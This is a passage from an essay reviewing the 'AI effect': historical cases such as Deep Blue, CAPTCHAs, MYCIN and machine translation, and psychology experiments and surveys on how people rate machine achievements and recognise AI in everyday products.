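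Kasparov's opinion also changed. In an essay for *Time* in March 1996, he wrote that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence" during the first game, when Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no immediate gain. He then learned that it had calculated far enough ahead to see that it would win the pawn back. He asked whether a move is intelligent if a machine makes it for entirely different reasons than he would. By 2010 he was much less generous, writing that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. His first change of opinion followed an explanation, as Weizenbaum would have predicted. His later remark is harder to interpret, because by then he had also lost the rematch and accused IBM of cheating.

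Many commentators dismissed the victory as "brute force". Deep Blue did rely on enormous amounts of search, but it also used a good deal of chess knowledge. The team had built special chips to judge thousands of features of a position, tuned those judgments with the help of grandmasters, and made the machine search promising lines further than others. Some of the disappointment came from within AI. John McCarthy had hoped that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics, and complained in 1997 that the field had instead behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing. McDermott disagreed, writing that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used almost the same comparison to argue that chess doesn't need thought.

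Hofstadter reached this verdict within days, and Kasparov's first doubts came within weeks. But people still take skill at chess, unlike skill at mental arithmetic, as a sign of a good mind, and grandmasters still compete for a world title. Only in machines did people stop treating chess skill as a sign of intelligence. Chollet's argument about how humans acquire the skill would justify this distinction.

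### Letters and speech

Reading printed letters was never much of a sign of intellect, since most six-year-olds can do it, but reading distorted ones was a better sign for a time. Around 2000, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues developed the CAPTCHA, a test in which website visitors type warped or cluttered characters to prove that they are human. Hernández-Orallo lists it with versions of the Turing test as a way to tell people from programs.

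Von Ahn and his colleagues said in advance that either a CAPTCHA would keep out programs or somebody would have solved a useful problem in AI. In 2014 Google announced that its software could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Later that year it introduced a new version that relied less on such puzzles and more on how visitors behaved. Google dropped the criterion once machines could meet it, as the AI effect predicts, but publicly credited "Artificial Intelligence technology" with the success. Von Ahn's group had chosen distorted text because machines were bad at reading it, and had never claimed that the task took great intelligence.

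John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, argued in 1969 that general speech recognition would remain out of reach until machines understood speech about as well as a native speaker. Speech recognition research nonetheless attracted funding during the 1970s. By the late 1990s people could buy dictation programs, and in 2011 Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong in a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers.

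Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, says that many people may no longer regard speech-to-text as AI, now that phones do it well. He adds that people increasingly name the task, as in "facial recognition", where they might once have said "AI". If he is right, speech recognition lost the label within eight years of Siri appearing on the iPhone. But he offers no survey, and people could always call speech recognition by its own name.

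### Expert systems

An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists to the facts of a case. Stanford researchers built one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT master's thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, gives an example of its rules. If a patient has meningitis that may be bacterial, the stained sample shows no organisms, and the patient has serious burns, then there is some evidence that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is the cause. MYCIN chained such rules together, and its recommendations were about as accurate as a doctor's. From 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to work out which components belonged in each order for a VAX computer.

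People had claimed that these tasks required an expert's judgment, and few would have disputed that for medicine. There was more disagreement about what MYCIN's success showed. The press and the companies took such programs as a sign that thinking machines were close. The Dreyfus brothers replied in 1986 that the programs were stuck at the stage of following rules, which human experts leave behind. This was consistent with their earlier scepticism of AI.

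Expert systems also complicate Weizenbaum's maxim that to explain is to explain away. Designers found early on that users distrusted answers given without reasons, so they made the programs show which rules they had used. Seeing the rules may have made MYCIN less mysterious, but it also made the program's advice easier to accept.

By the 1990s companies were selling much the same technology as "business rules" or customer service software. Hawley gives the tax program TurboTax as a current example of an expert system and asks, without answering, whether people still see such programs as AI or now see them as "just" a set of if-then statements. People continued to think that diagnosis takes intelligence, but MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals, so few patients or doctors had reason to reconsider.

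### Machine translation

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Newspapers covered it favorably, and Léon Dostert, a leader of the project, suggested that machines might be translating in several important fields within three to five years.

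In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that high-quality translation without human help was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from an imagined story about a boy who finds his toy box. A translator knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program he could imagine would have the knowledge of the world needed to work this out. In 1966 a committee chaired by Pierce, who later criticized speech research, told the American government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding collapsed.

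It is hard to say when machine translation succeeded because, as Darwiche pointed out, developers had replaced the standard of perfect accuracy with a much lower one. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, which made its output much more fluent. In March 2018 Microsoft claimed to match human translators on a set of Chinese news stories. That same year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk objected that Microsoft's judges had compared only single sentences. When they asked professional translators to judge whole documents, the preference for human work became much clearer.

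Hofstadter tested Google's translation service for an article in *The Atlantic* in January 2018, 64 years after the Georgetown demonstration. He collected blunders in French, German and Chinese and concluded that the program understood nothing it translated. His reaction was quite different from his reaction to chess, because he still held that good translation requires understanding and that the program's mistakes proved it.

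The table compares the dates of the cases. The last column gives the time between each achievement and the later verdict on it.

| Task | Earlier claim | Who held it | Feat | Later verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | A sign of genius | Many people | Calculating machines spread from the 1870s | "Mechanical" for Babbage by 1832; a stage act by the late 1800s | Verdict began about 40 years before the feat |
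| Chess | Close to the core of intellect (1958); needs general intelligence (1979) | In these strong forms, a few AI researchers | Deep Blue, 1997 | Needs no thought (Hofstadter, 1996) | Verdict a year before the match win |
| Distorted letters | Can tell humans from programs (about 2000) | A few security researchers | Google, 2014 | Google relies on it less and credits AI | Under a year |
| Speech recognition | Needs a native speaker's understanding (1969) | Pierce and a few others | Siri on the iPhone, 2011; Microsoft's test, 2016 | Perhaps no longer AI (Hawley, 2019) | Up to 8 years, unmeasured |
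| Expert advice | Needs an expert's judgment | Many people | MYCIN, 1970s; XCON, 1980 | Companies drop the AI label, early 1990s | 10 to 20 years |
| Translation | Needs knowledge of the world (1960) | Bar-Hillel and other specialists | Disputed; claims from 2018 | No agreed verdict | None |

There is no typical speed at which machine achievements stop counting as intelligence. In two of the six cases, people decided that the achievement didn't count as intelligence before a machine had managed it, and in the case of expert systems, mainly the name changed.

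### The AI label in lean and prosperous years

Phillips took her title from a remark she heard from people in the industry, that a successful program would no longer even be called AI. William Janeway, an investment banker, had similarly advised an MIT meeting in 1983 to finance only some parts of AI's future, perhaps "the ones that by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence".

Yet her evidence suggests that companies dropped the label because AI products had failed commercially. In 1986 analysts forecast an AI market of $2 billion to $12 billion by 1990. Actual revenue was about $400 million, though Phillips warns that the figures vary a lot between publications. She blames inexperienced managers, programs written in Lisp (a language few corporate customers could use), and products that needed months of expert help before they did anything useful. In the early 1990s, most financiers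 avoided companies with "artificial intelligence" in their description. The companies that survived talked about "knowledge management" or the customer's problem instead.

Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory and supervised Phillips's thesis, helped found Ascent Technology in 1986. The company made scheduling software for airlines and airports. Phillips writes that Winston's connection with the laboratory may have hurt the firm with venture capitalists, who were "still scared" of AI. In 2005 the *New York Times* reported that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" at the field's low point for fear of seeming like wild-eyed dreamers.

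Some of the renamed products did work, so the saying isn't baseless. i2 Technologies, founded by a former employee of Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, sold software for planning production and deliveries. Its 1998 revenue was $362 million, not far below the figure Phillips gives for the entire AI industry around 1990. Probably few of its customers thought they were buying AI. But i2 would have had good reasons to call its product planning software even if nobody had looked down on AI, since factory managers want to know whether parts will arrive on time.

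The reputation of the label "AI" also changed too fast to reflect the slow acceptance of working technology. In February 1985 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that AI was out of favour with venture capitalists, and that August it named AI as a likely growth area. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, Winston (1997) announced that "AI is back" after a September 1997 meeting where managers from Microsoft, Netscape, General Electric and Disney discussed products that used it. He had an interest in saying so, but the companies evidently no longer minded being associated with AI.

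Since then the AI label has spread to old techniques. Scientists have fitted curves to data for centuries, and few called it AI. Hawley, who trained as an astrophysicist, observes that the same methods now count as machine learning and therefore as AI, often because researchers want to benefit from the excitement. He noticed that he was inconsistent too, since he had written many programs that improved an answer step by step without thinking of them as learning, yet was delighted when a small neural network "learned" to add binary numbers. He then rebuilt the network's calculations in a spreadsheet, which dampened his enthusiasm a little, mainly because the work was tedious. Two years later he showed the original program to students and was excited again.

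Some companies that claim to use AI hardly use it. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies, and in about 40 per cent of them it found no sign that AI mattered to the product. Other people had often applied the label, but founders had little reason to object because start-ups with the label tended to raise more money. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

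According to Hofstadter's version of the AI effect, a technique stops being called AI once it works. In these episodes, companies dropped the AI label when it put off investors and adopted it when it attracted them, whether or not the technique worked.

### What case histories cannot show

Writers on the AI effect cite Deep Blue because it fits the pattern. Examples chosen because people later belittled them can't show how common that reaction is. To measure that, we would need a list of every feat that people once called a mark of intelligence and machines have since achieved, including those whose reputation never changed.

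In 1956 Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on logic. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Mathematicians did not conclude that proving theorems takes no thought. Neither program could do most of what mathematicians do, but Deep Blue was narrow too, and people still concluded that playing chess takes no thought.

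Go is a closer comparison. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, the Korean Go association gave it an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank. Commentators called one of its moves creative, and professionals began to study its games. AlphaGo also searched through possible moves, so critics could have called it "brute force" as well. One possible reason for the different reception is that AlphaGo had learned much of its judgment from data and from playing against itself, whereas programmers had supplied most of Deep Blue's. Another is that AI was fashionable again by 2016.

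The people who make the early claims are often not the people who later dismiss the feat. Pierce and Bar-Hillel said that machines would need understanding, and others built the systems that managed with less. The Dreyfus brothers never admired expert systems. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky's 1967 claim that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation", and his admission by 1982 that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Minsky changed his mind about how long the work would take, but no machine's success in the intervening years had forced him to. In the cases here, only Hofstadter and Kasparov clearly said one thing before a feat and another after it. Both were talking about chess, and Kasparov did so just after losing.

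A slow change in opinion may not require anyone to change their mind. Hawley quotes the novelist Douglas Adams's joke that whatever exists when you are born seems normal, whatever people invent before you are thirty-five seems exciting, and whatever comes later seems against the natural order. If the joke is partly right, technologies stop impressing people partly because new generations grow up with them. The 170 years Daston describes are far longer than anyone's life. Someone born in 1995 who is unimpressed by chess computers has not lowered her opinion of them, because she can't remember a time when the world champion could be sure of beating one.

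## Experiments on how people respond to machine achievements

We can't tell from the historical record what Hofstadter would have said about chess in 1996 if Deep Blue had lost the first game. Psychologists can get closer to answering that kind of question by choosing at random who hears about a machine's success, then comparing their answers with those of people who didn't hear about it. The best-known experiments of this kind use the name "AI effect", but they measured something different from what Tesler described.

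### What people consider essential to being human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, had the idea for their research when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, reports that people discussing the news seemed defensive to the two psychologists and tended to bring up what AI still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin turned to social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by their groups and how those groups differ from others. If people see AI as a rival group, they might protect their sense of being special by changing their minds about what makes someone human.

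To test this, the two psychologists listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten of them as shared with AI and ten as distinctive to humans.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Shared with AI | Logic, memory, language and communication; calculating; following rules; making forecasts; recognizing faces; detecting sounds and temperatures |
| Distinctive to humans | Having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships; being moral; being spiritual; feeling happy; feeling love |

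They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI are of each attribute. People rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that the people who read about AI would rate the shared attributes lower, but this didn't happen.

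Further experiments tested whether the effect arose because any article that describes a non-human thing in human terms makes readers think harder about what is human, or because participants guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The effect appeared each time, and in the last experiment, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it. Some comparison groups read no article, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to trees. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

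These results support at most half of the classic claim. People who heard about AI put more weight on what machines seem to lack, but no less on what machines can do. Logic became less important only relative to love or humour. That could matter to someone who has to choose between them, such as a head teacher planning a timetable, but it doesn't show that people decided logic never took intelligence.

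Santoro and Monin also never asked participants about intelligence. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they compare their finding to the way pocket calculators made mental algebra "irrelevant to demonstrating true intelligence". That comparison goes beyond their data. "Doing computations" was on their list of shared attributes, and participants who read about AI did not rate those attributes as less essential.

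The experiments all took place before ChatGPT made language models widely known. Monin guessed in 2023 that the effect was growing because people were constantly hearing about new AI achievements. He and Santoro also raise the possibility that it has weakened as people got used to them. People may also sort attributes differently now. Many have since talked to chatbots that make jokes and seem to have a personality, and it would be useful to know whether they still consider humour and personality distinctively human.

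### Thinking and acting

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three later experiments that did find the drop Santoro and Monin had predicted. The experiments had 920 participants, all in China, and focused on agency, the capacity to think and act, which includes planning, communication and self-control. Psychologists contrast agency with experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger and fear.

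In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT and its Chinese rival Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another group read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1, "more essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans". The second experiment had no control group and added abilities related to experience.

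In the third experiment, all participants read about advances in robots' agency. Half then read that robots' behaviour was enough to establish that they have agency similar to ours, and the other half read that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind the behaviour are fundamentally different. The table gives the average ratings.

| Experiment | What participants read | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
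| 1 | Robots have high agency | 4.65 | Not asked |
| 1 | Nothing | 5.01 | Not asked |
| 1 | Robots have low agency | 5.20 | Not asked |
| 2 | Robots have high agency | 4.85 | 6.12 |
| 2 | Robots have low agency | 5.27 | 6.19 |
| 3 | Robots' agency is similar to ours | 4.63 | 6.21 |
| 3 | Robots' behaviour doesn't establish that | 4.84 | 6.16 |

The effect on agency was moderate in the first two experiments and about half that size in the third. In the first, people who read about high agency scored about half a standard deviation below each of the other groups. Experience didn't change reliably in either experiment that measured it. This is the reverse of Santoro and Monin's pattern, in which the distinctive attributes rose and the shared ones didn't change.

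Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Earlier researchers asked about abilities that people have long seen as common to humans and machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, so ratings may have been low whatever participants read. Also, both groups in the second experiment read about robots, so both may already have been thinking about what robots lack. The first reason is only partly convincing, since Santoro and Monin's list also included language and logic, which people have prized for centuries. The second reason fits the figures better, because ratings of experience were already above 6 out of 7, which left little room for a rise.

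A bigger problem is the scale, on which participants rated whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT can plan and communicate may rate planning a point closer to the robot end because it now seems more essential to robots, while still thinking it just as essential to humans. Someone who now considers planning less essential to humans could give the same rating. Every group's average also stayed above 4, the midpoint, so on the whole participants still considered agency more essential for humans.

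Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to "distinctiveness threat", the worry that the line between humans and machines is disappearing. In the second experiment, people who read about high agency scored higher on this, 5.10 against 4.09 out of 7, but the threat accounted for only about a fifth of the drop. The questions used to measure it also capture opinion more than worry. One is whether the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines, and an engineer who is delighted by this could also agree strongly.

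Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, had already studied reactions to a human Go champion's defeat. They argued that people make up for such a loss by valuing other human attributes, which is close to what Santoro and Monin found. According to Xu and colleagues, Cha's group also saw no change in the importance of the threatened attributes.

People who say in a questionnaire that love and humour make us human may still leave them out of an application that software will read. Santoro and Monin wonder whether workers and students will come to emphasise their human side. *AI assessment changes human behavior* found something closer to the opposite among people who thought that an AI would assess them. They expected an AI to give more weight to analytical ability than a human assessor would, and described their own approach as more analytical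 and less intuitive. Four replications with 1,424 participants, some about job applications and college admissions, gave consistent results.

### When humanlike machines lower the standing of people

Tesler's account and social identity theory both suggest that people will defend the special status of humans. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that some machines instead make people think less of other people, an effect they call "assimilation-induced dehumanization". A person who sees a machine show social or emotional abilities starts to credit it with a humanlike mind, though a lesser one. She then judges real people by a standard closer to the machine's and sees them as less human.

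*How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, an article from the London School of Economics, describes a study in which participants saw robots display emotional behaviour such as dancing. The participants became more likely to support replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing workers in capsule dormitories. In another study, people who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating employees.

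The effect depends on what the machine can do. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, Kim and McGill told some participants that the dancing robot had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision. These participants came to see people as more human, apparently because the robot was too strange to serve as a comparison. In Kim and McGill's third study, the effect also weakened when machines seemed to have high cognitive ability alone, because participants then credited them with less of a mind.

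That last result matters most for the AI effect, because chess, translation and speech recognition are cognitive achievements. If Kim and McGill are right, such achievements should do relatively little to lower people's opinion of each other. The greater risk would come from machines that seem to have feelings, and feelings are what Santoro and Monin's participants emphasised when they heard about AI. If machines come to seem loving or funny, people may look for yet another attribute to set humans apart, or they may think less of humans, but we can't tell which from either group of experiments.

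The two findings are compatible because Santoro and Monin asked about humanity in general, while Kim and McGill looked mainly at how participants viewed and treated employees. A person can say that relationships are essential to being human and still see nothing wrong with giving night-shift employees meal shakes.

People don't always dislike a machine that threatens their distinctiveness. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) had participants watch a speaker argue either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they couldn't. The first group saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness, with an average of 5.06 against 4.08, but expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff and were more interested in having a robot as a companion. Participants found the speaker who denied that robots could have minds more convincing and knowledgeable, so a better performance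 probably doesn't explain the first group's greater comfort.

### The same work under a different name

Other researchers show all participants the same piece of work and vary only what they say about its author. Any difference in ratings must then come from what participants believe about the author. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reviews several such experiments.

In two experiments with about 150 people each, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) randomly labelled AI-generated paintings as made by a human or an AI. Participants considered the paintings labelled as human-made more beautiful and worth more money. Millet and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with music, paintings and posters, the largest with 800 people. Participants felt less awe at works labelled as AI-made and, when asked about creativity, rated them as less creative. The bias was stronger among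 people who believed that only humans can be creative.

People who think less of AI writing don't always act on that opinion. Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the opening of a short story by GPT-4. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it rated it less creative and less authentic than those who thought a person had, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much for the ending.

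People can prefer human work even when they don't know who made it. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2020) paired poems by an algorithm with poems by people and found a slight aversion to the algorithm's poems, whether or not participants knew which was which. The algorithm's poems may have been worse. Participants could reliably identify them when nobody had screened them, but not when a human had first chosen the better ones.

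The experiment by Nikolova and colleagues is much larger. In early 2025, they surveyed representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants read that many people don't drink enough water, then rated three slogans for a health campaign. Half read that "an Artificial Intelligence (AI)-powered marketing software" had written the slogans, and half that a marketing professional had. Before and after rating the slogans, participants said how meaningful they found the task. At the end, they could offer a slogan of their own.

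People shown the AI label rated the slogans lower in quality and trusted the author less. They also found the task slightly less meaningful, by about 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, but this difference wasn't statistically significant in either country alone. The effect on effort was larger. About 26 per cent of all participants offered a valid slogan, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points. Almost all of this reduction came from the Dutch participants. The drop was about 4.5 points in the Netherlands and less than one point in the United States, though the two results are not clearly different statistically.

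This experiment compares software with a professional, and the word "professional" itself suggests quality. Some of the difference might disappear if the human author were an intern. Participants may also have reasoned that software can produce as many slogans as the campaign needs, so there was no point in adding another.

People can respond in all these ways without denying that a machine is intelligent. A buyer pays less for a perfect copy of a famous painting than for the original, even though the copyist may have needed just as much skill, partly because the original is rare and connects her with the artist. An AI system can produce another thousand pictures by the evening, which is a good reason to pay less for one of them, however intelligent the system is. Conversely, an accountant may think her calculator has no intelligence and still trust its answers more than a colleague's.

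How much effort people think went into a work also affects how they rate it. In an experiment in which 2,753 people read stories by ChatGPT, those who knew that ChatGPT had written them gave lower ratings, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much effort readers thought had gone into the story. People often admire effort without taking it as a sign of intelligence. For example, we may praise a pupil who struggled to solve a problem but think that another who solved it easily is cleverer.

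Ratings of creativity come closer to the AI effect, because creativity is an ability that people ascribe to minds. If someone calls a painting creative when he thinks a person made it, but uncreative when he thinks a machine did, he is withholding credit for the same result. Chollet could defend him by arguing that we can infer more from the picture about a human painter's other abilities than about a machine's. But participants judged the works as well as their makers, and it is harder to justify finding the same picture less beautiful because a machine is thought to have made it.

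People may also think less of the task itself. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that people became more confident in their own creative ability after seeing work they believed came from generative AI than after seeing the same kind of work from a human peer. One explanation is that they saw the machine as a low standard and thought that if AI could do it, they could too. Weizenbaum's observer reacts similarly, thinking "I could have written that". This finding seems at odds with the Dutch result, in which participants were less willing to offer a slogan after reading the machine's, but people can feel confident about a task and still see no need to do it.

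### Explanations and visible reasoning

Weizenbaum believed that a program stops seeming intelligent once someone explains how it works. Recent experiments with explanations mostly start from the opposite expectation. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) predicted that an AI assistant would seem more intelligent if it gave reasons for its output. They showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion page with a built-in assistant. The assistant only summarized the post for some participants, and also tagged topics and checked facts for others. Some participants also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which briefly explained why the assistant had produced its output.

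Neither the panel nor the extra functions reliably changed how intelligent the assistant seemed, although participants noticed that the extra functions let it do more. The argument about independent successes implies that three abilities should count for more than one, but these three were closely related and participants saw them only briefly. With 135 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment also had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about a third of a standard deviation, so the panel could have had a small effect in either direction.

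More importantly, Weizenbaum had in mind explanations like his account of ELIZA, which let readers predict its replies. A panel that justifies one summary doesn't help anyone predict the next. When a doctor gives reasons for a prescription, we usually think her more intelligent, because giving good reasons is something intelligent people do. Mao and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study in which greater transparency made a system seem more intelligent.

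Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people take these steps for human deliberation, particularly when the text contains phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence". The steps often make the answer more accurate, but they don't always reflect how the model arrived at it, and many users see only a summary or a status label such as "reflecting". If Lack and colleagues are right, this kind of explanation strengthens the impression of a mind instead of removing it.

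They did not run an experiment, and they describe some of their evidence as anecdotal. In their account, people defer to a machine when they see a mind in it and also think it knows more than they do. They don't claim that seeing a mind is enough. Most of us are sure that our neighbours have minds, yet we wouldn't ask them to calculate a dose of medicine.

The third experiment by Xu and colleagues comes somewhat closer to testing Weizenbaum's claim. Participants who read that robots work by fundamentally different mechanisms were much less inclined to think that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring (4.02) than those who read that robots' agency is similar to ours (5.66). But the text told them what to conclude about robots, so we can't tell whether the point about mechanisms or the stated conclusion persuaded them. A better test would explain a program step by step without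 stating a conclusion, and ask participants how intelligent they think the program is before and after the explanation.

### How to find out whether people reclassify a task

None of these experiments asked participants how much intelligence a task takes both before and after they learned that a machine could do it. That would be the most direct test of Tesler's wording. To run it without deceiving participants, researchers would need tasks that machines can already do but most people don't know they can. One candidate might be using the plants and road markings in a photograph to work out where it was taken.

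Participants would first rate how much intelligence each task takes when a person does it. Some would then learn that a machine can do it, while a control group read something else about the task, such as its history. Everybody would then rate the task again. If Y is the average rating, M the group that hears about the machine and C the control group, the effect is

D = (Y_M,after − Y_M,before) − (Y_C,after − Y_C,before)

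The control group is necessary because ratings can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In the slogan experiment, Dutch participants who believed that a professional had written the slogans rated the task almost half a point less meaningful after doing it than before. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake such a drop for an effect of AI.

A negative D would show that people reclassify the task, but not why. To find out, the researchers could tell a third group that ten-year-olds do well at the task, and a fourth that crows do. If news about children lowers the ratings as much as news about machines, participants may just have learned that the task is easier than they thought. If news about machines and crows lowers the ratings but news about children doesn't, that would support Tesler's view that people reserve intelligence for humans. The researchers could also explain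 the machine's method to some participants to test Weizenbaum's claim.

Participants should also rate how intelligent the machine is, since someone can deny that it has any intelligence without deciding that the task requires less. If participants also say what else they think the machine could do, researchers can check whether those who dismiss it are right about its limits.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 15.7/d² people in each. They would need about 300 people per group to detect an effect the size of the one in Xu and colleagues' third experiment (about 0.23), and more than 6,000 to detect one the size of the AI label's effect on meaning (about 0.05). If they also collected ratings before the news, they would need fewer people, because they could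 account for existing differences between participants.

The researchers should also ask the same people again a few months later. Santoro and Monin's participants gave their ratings soon after reading about AI, and a change that lasts only an afternoon couldn't explain why someone permanently stops thinking that a task requires intelligence.

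## Surveys and text studies of how fast perceptions change

To see changes that take years, researchers need repeated surveys or large collections of dated text. The best-known survey of overlooked AI covers only one point in time, in 2024, but it gives an idea of how many people now use AI products without thinking of them as AI.

### Who notices AI in everyday products

In late 2024 the polling company Gallup asked 3,975 American adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36 per cent said yes, 50 per cent said no and 14 per cent weren't sure. Gallup also asked about six kinds of product it counts as AI-enabled: weather forecasts, streaming services, online shopping, social media, navigation, and voice assistants such as Siri. In the same week, 99 per cent had used at least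 one and 83 per cent at least four. Half of those who said no had used five or six.

Gallup (2025) has a good sample because it recruits its panel through random phone calls and addresses instead of taking volunteers. It reports a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. Its headline claim, that nearly two-thirds of Americans don't realize they use AI, is less reliable because it combines people who said no with people who weren't sure. Some of the unsure may have been admitting that they don't know how a weather app works.

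Jones (2025), in *Gallup Survey*, reports that most respondents recognized AI in assistants such as Siri and Alexa, but fewer recognized it in weather, map and streaming apps. Yet people seem to forget even assistants when asked whether they have used AI. The share who had used an assistant that week was 71 per cent among those who said they had used AI, 35 per cent among those who said they hadn't, and 47 per cent among the unsure. Weighted by group size, these shares imply that only about half of the people who had used an assistant said they had used an AI product. Many of the others would presumably have agreed that Siri is AI if Gallup had asked about it by name.

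The Pew Research Center tested recognition of AI more directly in December 2022, with a quiz for about 11,000 American adults. In each of six questions, respondents had to pick which of several everyday products or services uses AI. While 68 per cent picked the fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep, only 51 per cent picked the email service that sorts out spam, and 30 per cent got all six right. Spam filters have learned from examples since the early 2000s, so their low score fits the idea that people stop seeing older technology as AI. But spam filters also work out of sight, which would explain the score just as well.

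The gap between Gallup's 36 and 99 per cent depends partly on its definition of AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Under this definition, a man who thinks that finding the shortest route takes no intelligence could use a navigation app every day and correctly answer no. If he thinks so because of the AI effect, Gallup will record his opinion as ignorance. Weather apps are doubtful for another reason, because in 2024 most forecasts still came from simulations of atmospheric physics, which few meteorologists would call AI. The gap would still be wide without them, since at least 81 per cent of respondents had used each of four other kinds of product.

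Neither survey can show that anyone stopped calling a technology AI, because some respondents may never have known it was AI. They may not know, for example, that their streaming service learns from what they watch. Age differences don't help much either. If people stop noticing AI because they grew up with it, young adults should report less of it, but 46 per cent of those under 30 said they had used AI that week, against 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over. This may be because young people use chatbots more, and almost everyone calls a chatbot AI.

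Repeating Gallup's two questions every year would help if the list of products stayed the same. Even then, recognition could rise just because companies started printing "AI" on their apps. A researcher would have to record how companies advertised each product at the time, or ask about products whose makers had never mentioned AI.

### Whether people see more mind in machines than before

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review article, cites a study in which most American participants attributed at least some phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience, to language models. In that study, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked about ChatGPT. The figure usually quoted from it, 67 per cent, includes everyone who allowed some possibility of consciousness, even those who thought it very unlikely.

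Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate 26 entities, including 14 AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity to feel pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. This result is compatible with the previous one, because someone who gives ChatGPT 2 out of 100 has attributed some experience to it but hardly affects the average. A person could also doubt that a chatbot feels pleasure or pain while suspecting that it is aware of something.

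Neither result is much evidence about intelligence, which Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, treat as distinct from experience. Ladak and colleagues came closer to measuring intelligence by asking how well each entity can make plans, work towards goals and control itself. Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems, about the same as a chicken. If people dismissed every game that machines have mastered, we wouldn't expect a game-playing program to come first. But participants had read only two sentences about each entity, and those sentences may have influenced their answers.

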